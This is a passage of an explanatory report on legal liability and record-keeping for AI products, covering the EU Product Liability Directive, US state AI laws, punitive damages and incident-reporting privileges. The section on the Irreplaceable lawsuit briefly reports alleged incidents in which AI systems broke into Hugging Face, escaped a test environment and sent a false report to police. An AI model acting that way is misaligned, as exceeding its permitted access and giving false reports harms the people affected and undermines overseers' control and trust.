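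The changes to the rules could matter most for punitive damages, because the family now claims that OpenAI weakened its protections deliberately. A change log would show that somebody altered the instruction, but the reason would be just as important. If the approval note recorded advice that flat refusals leave suicidal people without help, the change might look like a reasonable judgement. If it recorded only a wish to keep people talking, the family's claim would be much stronger.

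### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing nearby. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he was solely to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking.

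On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a crash and the driver 67 percent. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads for which it wasn't designed. The NTSB had recommended such limits to carmakers in 2017, which helped the plaintiffs show that the danger was foreseeable and that a safer design was available.

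Citing a technical standard helped Tesla but did not win it the case. Hurwitz and Lu describe how the company sought to cite SAE J3016, an industry classification of automated driving, to show that its system was "level 2" and needed constant supervision by the driver. The plaintiffs argued that this evidence was unfairly prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. The jury could accept that the driver should have been watching and still blame Tesla for how it designed and described the system.

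The two sides also fought over the crash data. The car had sent a data file to Tesla's servers shortly after the collision, but Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the file. The plaintiffs' expert then recovered data from the car's computer, including evidence of the upload, and Tesla found its copy. Tesla said it had made a mistake and hadn't hidden anything. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected obstacles ahead but failed to respond properly, and they used Tesla's handling of the data to attack the company's credibility.

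In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had already said that it would appeal.

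## When do records shift the burden of proof or supply a defence?

In the Tesla case, the dispute over missing crash data helped the plaintiffs attack the company's credibility, but they still had to prove that the car was defective. Under EU law from 9 December 2026, however, if a company fails to disclose relevant evidence about its product, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

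American law more often changes the burden of proof through statutes. Breaking a safety statute can establish that a company was negligent, and a few states give some protection to companies that keep records or test their systems.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The new rule comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved the start one day earlier, closing a gap that would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive.

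Software counts as a product, including software that people use over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Under the directive's preamble, information is not a product, so a chatbot company might argue that a claim is about what the chatbot wrote rather than the software itself.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. A job applicant rejected by biased software would therefore usually have to rely on a different law.

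A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, but not because somebody else contributed to the harm.

### Article 7: what counts as defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability of the product to keep learning after release. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court must also consider any failure to do so. This could matter to a company that sells self-harm detection software to chatbot developers.

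For most products, the court judges safety as of the date the company put the product on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product after that, the court uses the date that control ended. An online chatbot may never leave its developer's control, because the developer can update it at any time. If the developer learns of a weakness in March, showing that the chatbot was as safe as people could expect in January may not be enough.

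A safer version released in June wouldn't by itself prove that the January version was defective.

### Article 9: disclosure

An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company can also ask for evidence from the injured person, such as medical records, if it shows that it needs this evidence for its defence.

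The court can protect trade secrets and can order a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, so a company that hands over 40 million lines of unexplained log data might have to explain them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, explains that a company may have to compile or classify its evidence instead of producing documents as they are. The firm also warns that many member states don't protect communications with in-house lawyers.

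### Article 10: the presumptions

The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 helps in five situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
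| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the missing element is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The injured person has to prove the breach in the second row and the malfunction in the third. The last row covers technically or scientifically complex cases, and AI cases are obvious candidates. An injured user might show that a defect was likely but be unable to prove it because nobody can explain why the model gave a particular answer.

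All five presumptions are rebuttable, so the company can still win by proving the opposite.

### Article 11: the exemptions

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving one of several facts, such as that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. Showing only that it obeyed the law is not enough.

Another exemption applies if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market, but a manufacturer can't claim it if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. If an update in March made a chatbot more dangerous, the developer can't use a clean test report from January to claim the exemption.

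The third important exemption is the "development risk" defence. The company must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at launch or while it controlled the product. A file showing that the company's own tests found no defect wouldn't be enough. By 2026, researchers had published studies of how safeguards weaken in long conversations, so a developer launching a chatbot in 2027 would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered this weakness.

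### One claim, two companies

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in Lithuania in January 2027. A 24-year-old woman talks to it every night for six weeks and then attempts suicide. She survives with lasting injuries and sues. She gives the court her hospital records and a copy of the conversations, which show that she repeatedly described a plan. The court finds her claim plausible and orders the company to disclose its test reports, change log and records of any alerts about her account.

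In the first version, the company produces all of them. The tests covered long conversations, and the log shows that the software flagged her account in the fifth week. A reviewer opened the alert eight minutes later and offered her a direct line to a crisis service, which she declined.

The court has no reason to presume a defect for lack of disclosure, so the woman has to prove one. Her expert might use the test reports to argue that the software should have flagged her in the third week. She could also ask for the presumption for complex cases, but she would first have to show that a defect was likely. She might well lose on these facts.

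Complete records don't guarantee that result. If the log showed that nobody had opened the alert, it would be some of her best evidence against the company.

In the second version, the company produces its published safety policy and a one-page summary of its tests. It has the alert log but refuses to hand it over, even after the court offers to protect its trade secrets. The court must now presume that the chatbot was defective.

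The woman still needs to establish causation. She can argue that self-harm is a typical result of a chatbot failing to respond to a suicide plan, so the court should also presume the causal link. The company might object that its refusal created only a general presumption of a defect, and that nobody can say what harm is typical of an unidentified defect. The directive doesn't settle this. If the court sides with her, the company has to disprove the defect or the link, and the log it withheld may be the only record that could help.

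The case is harder if the company never kept a log, or deleted it on a normal schedule before it knew of any dispute. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so the company could argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything. The woman would then have to rely on another presumption. The missing log might help her show that proof is excessively difficult, but she would still need evidence that a defect or causal link was likely.

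A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. The AI Act's ten-year period for keeping technical files roughly matches the ten-year limit, but its six-month minimum for logs is much shorter.

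### Which countries have adopted the directive

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In August, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed its bill in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). German bills then go to the Bundesrat, which represents the states, before the president signs them.

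A delay could affect people's claims because, under general EU law, an individual usually can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has put it into national law. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person harmed by the delay may be able to sue the state.

The directive generally forbids stricter or weaker national rules, but some differences will remain. For example, Finland will continue to exclude the development risk defence, while Germany will mostly keep it. Reed Smith also reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier to obtain. The directive doesn't expressly allow this change in wording, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

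### Can postponed AI Act duties trigger a presumption?

The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems almost certainly can't trigger a presumption of defect yet. Article 10 requires a breach of a mandatory safety requirement, and a duty that starts in December 2027 isn't mandatory before then. A person injured in January 2027 couldn't gain the presumption by showing that the developer lacked the technical file that the AI Act will require. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models doesn't qualify either, because it is voluntary.

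Other requirements already apply, such as EU medical device law for medical software. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but a court would have to decide whether they are product safety requirements and whether they are meant to protect an individual user from the harm in question.

A claimant could also cite the postponed rules as evidence of the safety people are entitled to expect under Article 7. The company would reply that legislators deliberately gave developers more time. But the presumption that applies when a company fails to disclose evidence doesn't depend on the AI Act.

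Even after the high-risk duties begin, not every fault in a file will matter. Suppose a medical triage tool sends home a patient who is having a heart attack. A failure by the developer to test the tool's accuracy as the law required would be closely connected to the harm, but a missing signature on an adequate test report probably wouldn't be.

### Breaking a statute in the United States

American courts have a similar idea, called negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy that was travelling at night without the lights the law required. New York's highest court held that breaking such a rule without an excuse was "negligence in itself", not just evidence of it.

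The statute must aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the injured person. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner had ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep into the sea. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to prevent disease.

States apply the doctrine differently, and some treat a breach of a statute only as evidence of negligence. In California, where the Raines are suing OpenAI, a breach creates a rebuttable presumption that the company failed to take due care. The plaintiff must show that the breach caused the injury and that the statute was meant to protect people like the injured person from that kind of injury. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have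 done.

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot without the crisis protocol that California's SB 243 requires, and a user in crisis dies. The family could argue that SB 243 exists to prevent this harm, but they would still have to prove that a protocol would probably have made a difference. If the company had a good protocol but hadn't published it on its website, it would also have broken the statute, but that violation probably wouldn't have caused the death.

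In a product liability case, the plaintiff may not need to show carelessness. Under the American Law Institute's influential *Restatement* of product liability law, a product that violates a product safety statute is defective with regard to the risk the statute was meant to reduce. A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot law is a product safety statute.

### Obeying a statute

Obeying every relevant statute helps a company but doesn't settle the case. Courts usually treat safety laws as minimum standards because legislators can't foresee every danger and may take years to respond to new ones. A jury can therefore decide that a reasonable company would have done more. The crisis protocol in the previous example might satisfy SB 243, but the company might still be negligent if it knew the protocol failed in long conversations.

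Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, a manufacturer that followed a mandatory federal safety standard gets a rebuttable presumption that it isn't liable for the risk that standard covers. This doesn't yet help chatbot companies much, because chatbots have no federal safety standard. Colorado's product liability law presumes that a product wasn't defective if it complied with an applicable government standard, and that it was defective if a breach of such a standard contributed to the injury.

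Compliance protects a company most when federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter blocked state-law claims about its safety. Congress has given AI developers no comparable protection.

### Utah: a defence for mental health chatbots

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a defence. The law covers chatbots that use generative AI to hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition.

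The supplier must prove that it did all of the following:

1. It created, maintained and implemented a written safety policy.
2. It kept documentation on the underlying models, training data, health privacy compliance, data sharing and its continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety.
3. It filed the policy with the state.
4. It was following every requirement of the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation.

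The policy must state the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limits, and describe 15 procedures. These include involving licensed therapists, responding to acute danger in real time and putting users' safety before profit. Suppliers must also test the chatbot before release, and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would. That is a demanding comparison, and HB 452 includes no method for making it.

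The defence applies only to state licensing claims, meaning accusations of unlawful or unprofessional conduct such as practising therapy without a licence. It doesn't cover negligence claims, product liability claims, or breaches of HB 452's own rules on privacy, advertising and disclosure, which carry fines of up to $2,500 per violation. National Law Review describes it as a defence to "violations of the law", which is broader than the statute's wording.

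A supplier doesn't have to file a policy, but it can't use the defence unless it does. Filing an ambitious policy is also risky, because a supplier that misses any of its own targets could lose the defence.

### Texas: finding your own violation

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* mainly prohibits intentional misuse of AI. For example, it bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or violence. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for violations, and only after giving the defendant 60 days to correct them.

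A defendant can avoid liability if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, deployer or other person
- through testing, including red teaming
- by following guidelines from state agencies
- through an internal review, if it also substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework

Following the NIST framework is therefore a defence only if the company also found the violation through an internal review. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, a law firm's summary, treats compliance with the framework as a separate defence, which could give companies false confidence.

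The clause doesn't expressly require the company to fix the violation, or to find it before the Attorney General does. Read literally, it could protect a company that discovered a violation in testing and didn't fix it, though a court might reject that reading.

The law also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter". This presumption may not add much, because the prohibitions are mostly about intent. The law gives a company no defence against an injured user's claim for negligence or defective design.

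### Colorado: records without a defence

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, and would have given a defence to those that followed a recognised framework and corrected their violations. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the duty to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

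Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, loan or home. Developers must tell the organisations using their software what it is for, what its known limits are and how to use it properly. Developers and these organisations must keep records for at least three years, including version numbers and change logs where relevant.

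Companies get no general defence in return. Complying with the law "is not a defense" to breaking any other law, and product liability claims are unaffected. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation if the Attorney General thinks it can be corrected. EPIC, a privacy group, criticises the law for not letting people sue companies that violate their rights under it.

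Documents can still protect a developer if somebody sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over such a decision. The developer is liable only if the software was used in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to in a contract. Suppose the instructions for a recruitment tool say that employers must not use it to reject applicants automatically. If an employer does so anyway, the developer has a good defence. But if the developer advertised that the tool would "reject 90 percent of applicants automatically", the instructions won't protect it.

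A general-purpose chatbot can also be exempt from the law if its developer doesn't market or intend it for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using its output for them. The law doesn't expressly require the developer to check whether users obey the policy.

The state was still writing the detailed rules in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that companies would have too little time to prepare. The Attorney General's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise wasn't binding.

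| State | Who benefits | Claims covered | Injury claims covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | State licensing claims | No |
| Texas | Anyone the Attorney General sues under the act | Violations of the act | No |
| Colorado | Developers of decision-making software | State discrimination claims over uses they didn't intend or promote | No |

### Safety or paperwork?

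The argument for these rules is that a legal reward gives companies a reason to test and keep records before anyone gets hurt. That work costs money now, while a lawsuit may never come. Small companies can also see from a list of conditions what the state expects. The Texas clause in particular makes companies less afraid to look for violations, since they might otherwise face a penalty for each one they discover.

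Critics can object that such rules reward a company for having the right documents instead of a safe product. Suppose one Utah supplier tests its chatbot carefully but never files a policy, while another files an excellent policy and follows it but tests its chatbot only on short, easy conversations. If the state accused both of practising therapy without a licence, only the second could use the defence.

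How serious this objection is depends on what judges are willing to examine. Utah requires the supplier to have implemented and followed its policy, not just written one. A judge could decide that short, easy conversations can't show that a chatbot is as safe as a therapist, and reject the defence. But if the judge asked only whether the supplier had carried out the tests in its policy, weak tests would be enough. The objection is stronger against the Texas clause because that clause doesn't expressly require the company to fix anything.

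These rewards are also small, because none of the three provisions covers claims from injured users and their families, which are likely to be the most expensive claims against chatbot companies. Legislators could offer more. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain negligence and other tort claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. A similar rule for chatbots would be a much stronger incentive to keep good records, but it could also deny compensation to someone injured by a danger the framework didn't address.

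The EU directive reduces this problem because a court can examine a company's complete file and still hold it liable for a defective product. But the directive's presumption for failing to disclose evidence works best against a company that has records and withholds them. A company that never kept records may be in a better position, at least until another law requires it to keep them.

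## Does writing down a known risk increase liability?

Writing down a risk can increase a company's liability because a dated warning helps to prove that the harm was foreseeable. If senior managers read the warning and did nothing, it can also support punitive damages. The plaintiff's lawyers in K.G.M. relied heavily on internal documents to win such damages. But a company that never looks for a risk may be careless for that reason alone. Involving lawyers offers only limited protection, since lawyer-client privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts.

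### Four files on the same risk

Take the invented chatbot company again. On 10 September an alert about a user in danger arrives, nobody opens it, and he dies the next day. The company's file on unread alerts could look like any of these:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Never examined | A design document that promises human review, but no forecast of alerts |
| Found and ignored | A March forecast that reviewers will leave 4,100 true alerts unread each month, but no response to it |
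| Found and accepted | The same forecast, with a signed note explaining why the company went ahead |
| Found and fixed | The same forecast, hiring records from August, and a log showing that unread true alerts fell to 200 a month |

If the company never examined the risk, truthfully saying it didn't know is little help against a negligence claim, because the family only has to show that a reasonable company would have known. The family's expert could point out that simply comparing expected alerts with the reviewers' capacity would have revealed the backlog.

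Ignorance is a better defense against punitive damages. In California, plaintiffs in a case like this would usually try to prove that the company consciously disregarded people's safety, which is hard if nobody there knew of the danger. But if a manager had written "don't run the numbers, or we'll have to hire people", a jury could infer that the manager already suspected what the numbers would show.

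A forecast of harm that everyone ignored is probably the worst document for a company to have. It shows that the company could foresee the harm, and the lack of a response suggests that nobody weighed the danger. If the forecast stayed in an engineer's folder, though, the plaintiff may not be able to show that a senior manager knew about the danger, as punitive damages normally require. The company might also argue that the forecast was one of 300 warnings that month and that most of them were wrong, but that argument would make the other 299 relevant too.

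The effect of a signed risk acceptance is the hardest to predict. The company can no longer dispute that the harm was foreseeable, but the document may be its best evidence of reasonable care. Suppose it shows that managers tried to hire ten reviewers, found only four, told the team to open the most urgent alerts first and agreed to reconsider on 1 June. A jury could find that reasonable, but it could also ask why the company didn't admit fewer users or, if the June review never happened, why not.

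Recording a bad reason for accepting a known risk is worse for a company than recording no reason. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The court cited evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel system was vulnerable and put off cheap improvements after weighing lives against profits.

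A jury may punish a company for analysing a risk even if the analysis is sound. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave car-safety scenarios to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish a company more heavily if it had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the lives it would save. Putting a higher value on each life led to higher awards, even though it should favour more safety. Participants read short descriptions and didn't hear a defence or deliberate with other jurors, so a real trial might turn out differently. The result is still a reason to record the alternatives and practical obstacles as well as the value placed on each life.

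The company that found and fixed the problem has the strongest case that it took reasonable care, but it could still lose. The user's alert may have been one of the 200 that reviewers still missed. If another user had died in June, her family would learn from the same file that the company had known about the backlog for three months. They would also want to tell the jury about the August hiring, but a rule of evidence may stop them.

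### Repairs after an injury

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely as proof of negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is mainly meant to avoid discouraging repairs, since a company might delay one if a jury could treat it as an admission of fault. A repair is also fairly weak evidence of fault, because even careful companies learn from accidents.

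The June user's family therefore couldn't use the August hiring to prove that the company had been careless in June. They might be able to use it to prove that the company could have found enough reviewers, but only if the company disputed this. The family could also use a repair to prove who controlled the system, if that was in dispute, or to contradict a witness. Judges tend to be careful with this last use, because almost any repair contradicts a witness who claims that the product was safe.

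The rule has other limits:

- It covers only measures taken after the injury in question. The August hiring came after the June death but before the September one, so the rule could exclude it from the first case but not from the second. This matters to AI companies, which update their products constantly and may face dozens of claims.
- Many federal courts apply it to the repair but not to the investigation that led to it. A jury might never hear about the new reviewers but still see the report that recommended them.
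- It limits what a jury can hear, but not what the other side can obtain in discovery.
- It doesn't cover warnings from before the injury, such as the March forecast.

State rules can be narrower. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The Raines are suing in a California court, so they may be able to cite OpenAI's later changes to ChatGPT as evidence of defective design, though not of negligence. The federal judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases would normally apply the federal rule, which covers both strict liability and negligence claims.

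### The Irreplaceable complaint

The warnings discussed so far were in private files, but a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 relied heavily on what company leaders had said in public. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously running research into more capable ones.

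In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits allege that the companies know that their systems don't consistently behave as intended and that no reliable method exists to control them. As evidence of this knowledge, they quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite recent incidents, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July, which they say the company discovered only days later, and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police.

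Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The lawsuit is at an early stage, and no court has found the allegations true.

The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a serious interference with the public's health, safety or use of property. A company's knowledge can decide such a claim. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld paint makers' liability because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that this use was hazardous.

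That knowledge concerned one use of one product, while most of the executives' quotations concern AI in general. Amodei's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic knew a particular model would contact the police, and Altman made his remark the year OpenAI was founded, long before ChatGPT existed. The incidents are better evidence, because a company that has investigated one escape from a test environment can hardly argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

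The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property themselves. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they diverted resources from other work to address AI's dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. But lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were cautious about the broader idea of suing over a catastrophe before it happens.

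### Warnings to investors

The nonprofits also quote Anthropic's share-offering document. In an amended version from November, the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the insurance industry can cover.

Leaving out its risks could have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits, because American securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the material risks, and investors can sue if it omits one. Courts have also allowed investors to sue companies that presented a danger as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). They include a warning that the technology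 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

The document is good evidence that Anthropic recognised these dangers by October 2026, but poor evidence of fault, because a careful company and a reckless one would both have had to warn investors. To judge fault, a court would need to know what the company did about the dangers.

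Speaking openly about safety can also hurt a company outside court. Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could lead to "political backlash" or disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

### Does candour help or hurt?

In an October 2026 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expect companies' chief lawyers to push for less candour, and call that "the rational legal move". They also write that the companies' lawyers will probably argue that the companies spoke about the dangers often and worked to protect users.

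The column contains no evidence that lawyers have already changed what staff write. Neither argument works for every warning. A parent wouldn't learn from a chief executive's speech about human extinction that a chatbot's safeguards may weaken in long conversations, so the speech would be a weak defence to a claim that the company failed to warn that parent. An internal warning about long conversations, followed by a fix within two weeks, would be much better evidence of care.

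Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that thorough documentation reduces liability for careful developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to obtain. They also cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry let safety problems persist behind formal compliance.

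These findings concern different readers from Viscusi's experiment, although the two seem to conflict. An insurer reads the whole file before anything has gone wrong and can reward a company for finding problems, while a jury may see only one page of it after somebody has died. The nuclear research also records what professionals expected, so it doesn't show that companies with better files paid less in damages.

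### Protected reporting in aviation and medicine

Some industries have tried to reduce this conflict by protecting people who report dangers. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain ridge on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

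The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Under this Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes identifying details and warns the industry about hazards. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA has not found them in violation in the previous five years.

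Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to an independent patient safety organisation, and injured patients generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court.

| | Aviation reporting system | Patient safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the protection | The person who reports | The hospital or clinic, and its staff |
| What it protects them from | FAA penalties | Use of the analysis in most court cases |
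| If the event injured somebody | Accidents are excluded | The protection still applies |
| What injured people can still seek | The airline's own records | Medical records and other ordinary records |

Denmark provides some evidence that protecting people who report mistakes increases reporting. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting without punishment for aviation staff, and also made it an offence not to report. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. Controllers are unlikely to have made 60 times as many mistakes, so the reform probably revealed many that they had previously kept quiet. Because the reform made both changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the protection.

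NASA's aviation safety reporting system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, up from a few thousand in its early years. Air traffic has also grown, and filing a report has become much easier.

The evidence from hospitals is weaker. In a 2019 survey by the US health department's inspector general, 59 percent of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Most of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm, but the survey didn't measure whether staff reported more mistakes. An earlier study by the same office found that hospital staff had failed to report 86 percent of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients in October 2008, a few months before the detailed federal rules took effect. Often they hadn't realised that they should report the event. Legal protection can't solve that problem, and an AI company would face it too if staff weren't sure whether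 an odd reply from a chatbot counted as an incident.

### Would similar protection for AI hide evidence?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers share more information about incidents with one another. A law could encourage this by copying the incident-reporting system used in aviation or the one used in hospitals. The main objection is that injured people would lose evidence they need.

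The objection is strong against a copy of the hospital law, because the same privilege would hurt an injured user's case more than it hurts a patient's. In the unread-alerts case, the family could still get the alert log, the user's conversations and the staffing plan. They couldn't get the company's later analysis, which might show that managers missed the backlog because a weekly report was misleading. A hospital patient's family can't get the hospital's analysis either, but they can give the medical records to another doctor, who can often work out what went wrong. An outside expert would find this much harder with a chatbot whose model, filters and alert thresholds had all changed since the death.

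A company might also try to put its ordinary risk assessments into the protected channel. In a similar dispute in 2017, Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the 2005 act to withhold reports of harmful incidents that state law required it to keep. An AI law could likewise exclude from the privilege any record that another law requires, such as the risk assessments that Adam's Law will require. The March forecast should also stay outside the privilege, because the company needed it to decide how many reviewers to hire.

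Supporters can reply that some of the lost evidence wouldn't exist without the protection, since staff who fear a lawsuit may never write the analysis. This is plausible, and the Danish figures give it some support. But the protection mainly benefits future users and takes evidence away from people who are already hurt, and it is hard to defend a law that gives those people nothing in return. The law could require the company to give the injured person a factual account of what happened, including the relevant logs and version numbers, before it could claim any protection for its analysis.

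Copying the aviation system would hide much less. The law could protect an engineer who reports a near miss from dismissal or a fine, while leaving the company open to lawsuits. California's SB 53 already does part of this by protecting certain employees who report catastrophic dangers and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. It also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but doesn't bar their use in lawsuits. But VandeHei and Allen are mostly concerned about the company's lawyers, who would still have the same reasons to discourage frank memos.

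Congress chose narrower protection for reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under a 2022 law, plaintiffs can't use a company's report to the federal cybersecurity agency, or documents created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court, but they can still obtain every other record of the attack. If AI incident reports had the same protection, a developer could tell the government frankly what had gone wrong, and the chatbot user's family would still get the March forecast.

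## How far can the records be trusted?

Most outside research on AI safety records relies on documents that companies publish, because researchers rarely see the internal ones. Such research can show what a company disclosed, but usually not what its staff did. Finding that out tends to take an investigation, a lawsuit or an audit with access to internal records.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The law gave researchers an early chance to see whether companies would publish legally required AI records.

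For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in late 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers also emailed the employers and found two reports the students had missed. In total, they found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers don't mean that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. One test is whether the software's score counts for more than any other factor, so only one of two employers using the same program may need an audit. An employer with no visible report might not use such software, might have posted the report where the students didn't find it, or might have kept its audit private. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said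 the law didn't apply to them.

The researchers call this problem "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that complied, but they can't tell how many of the others should have. The sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

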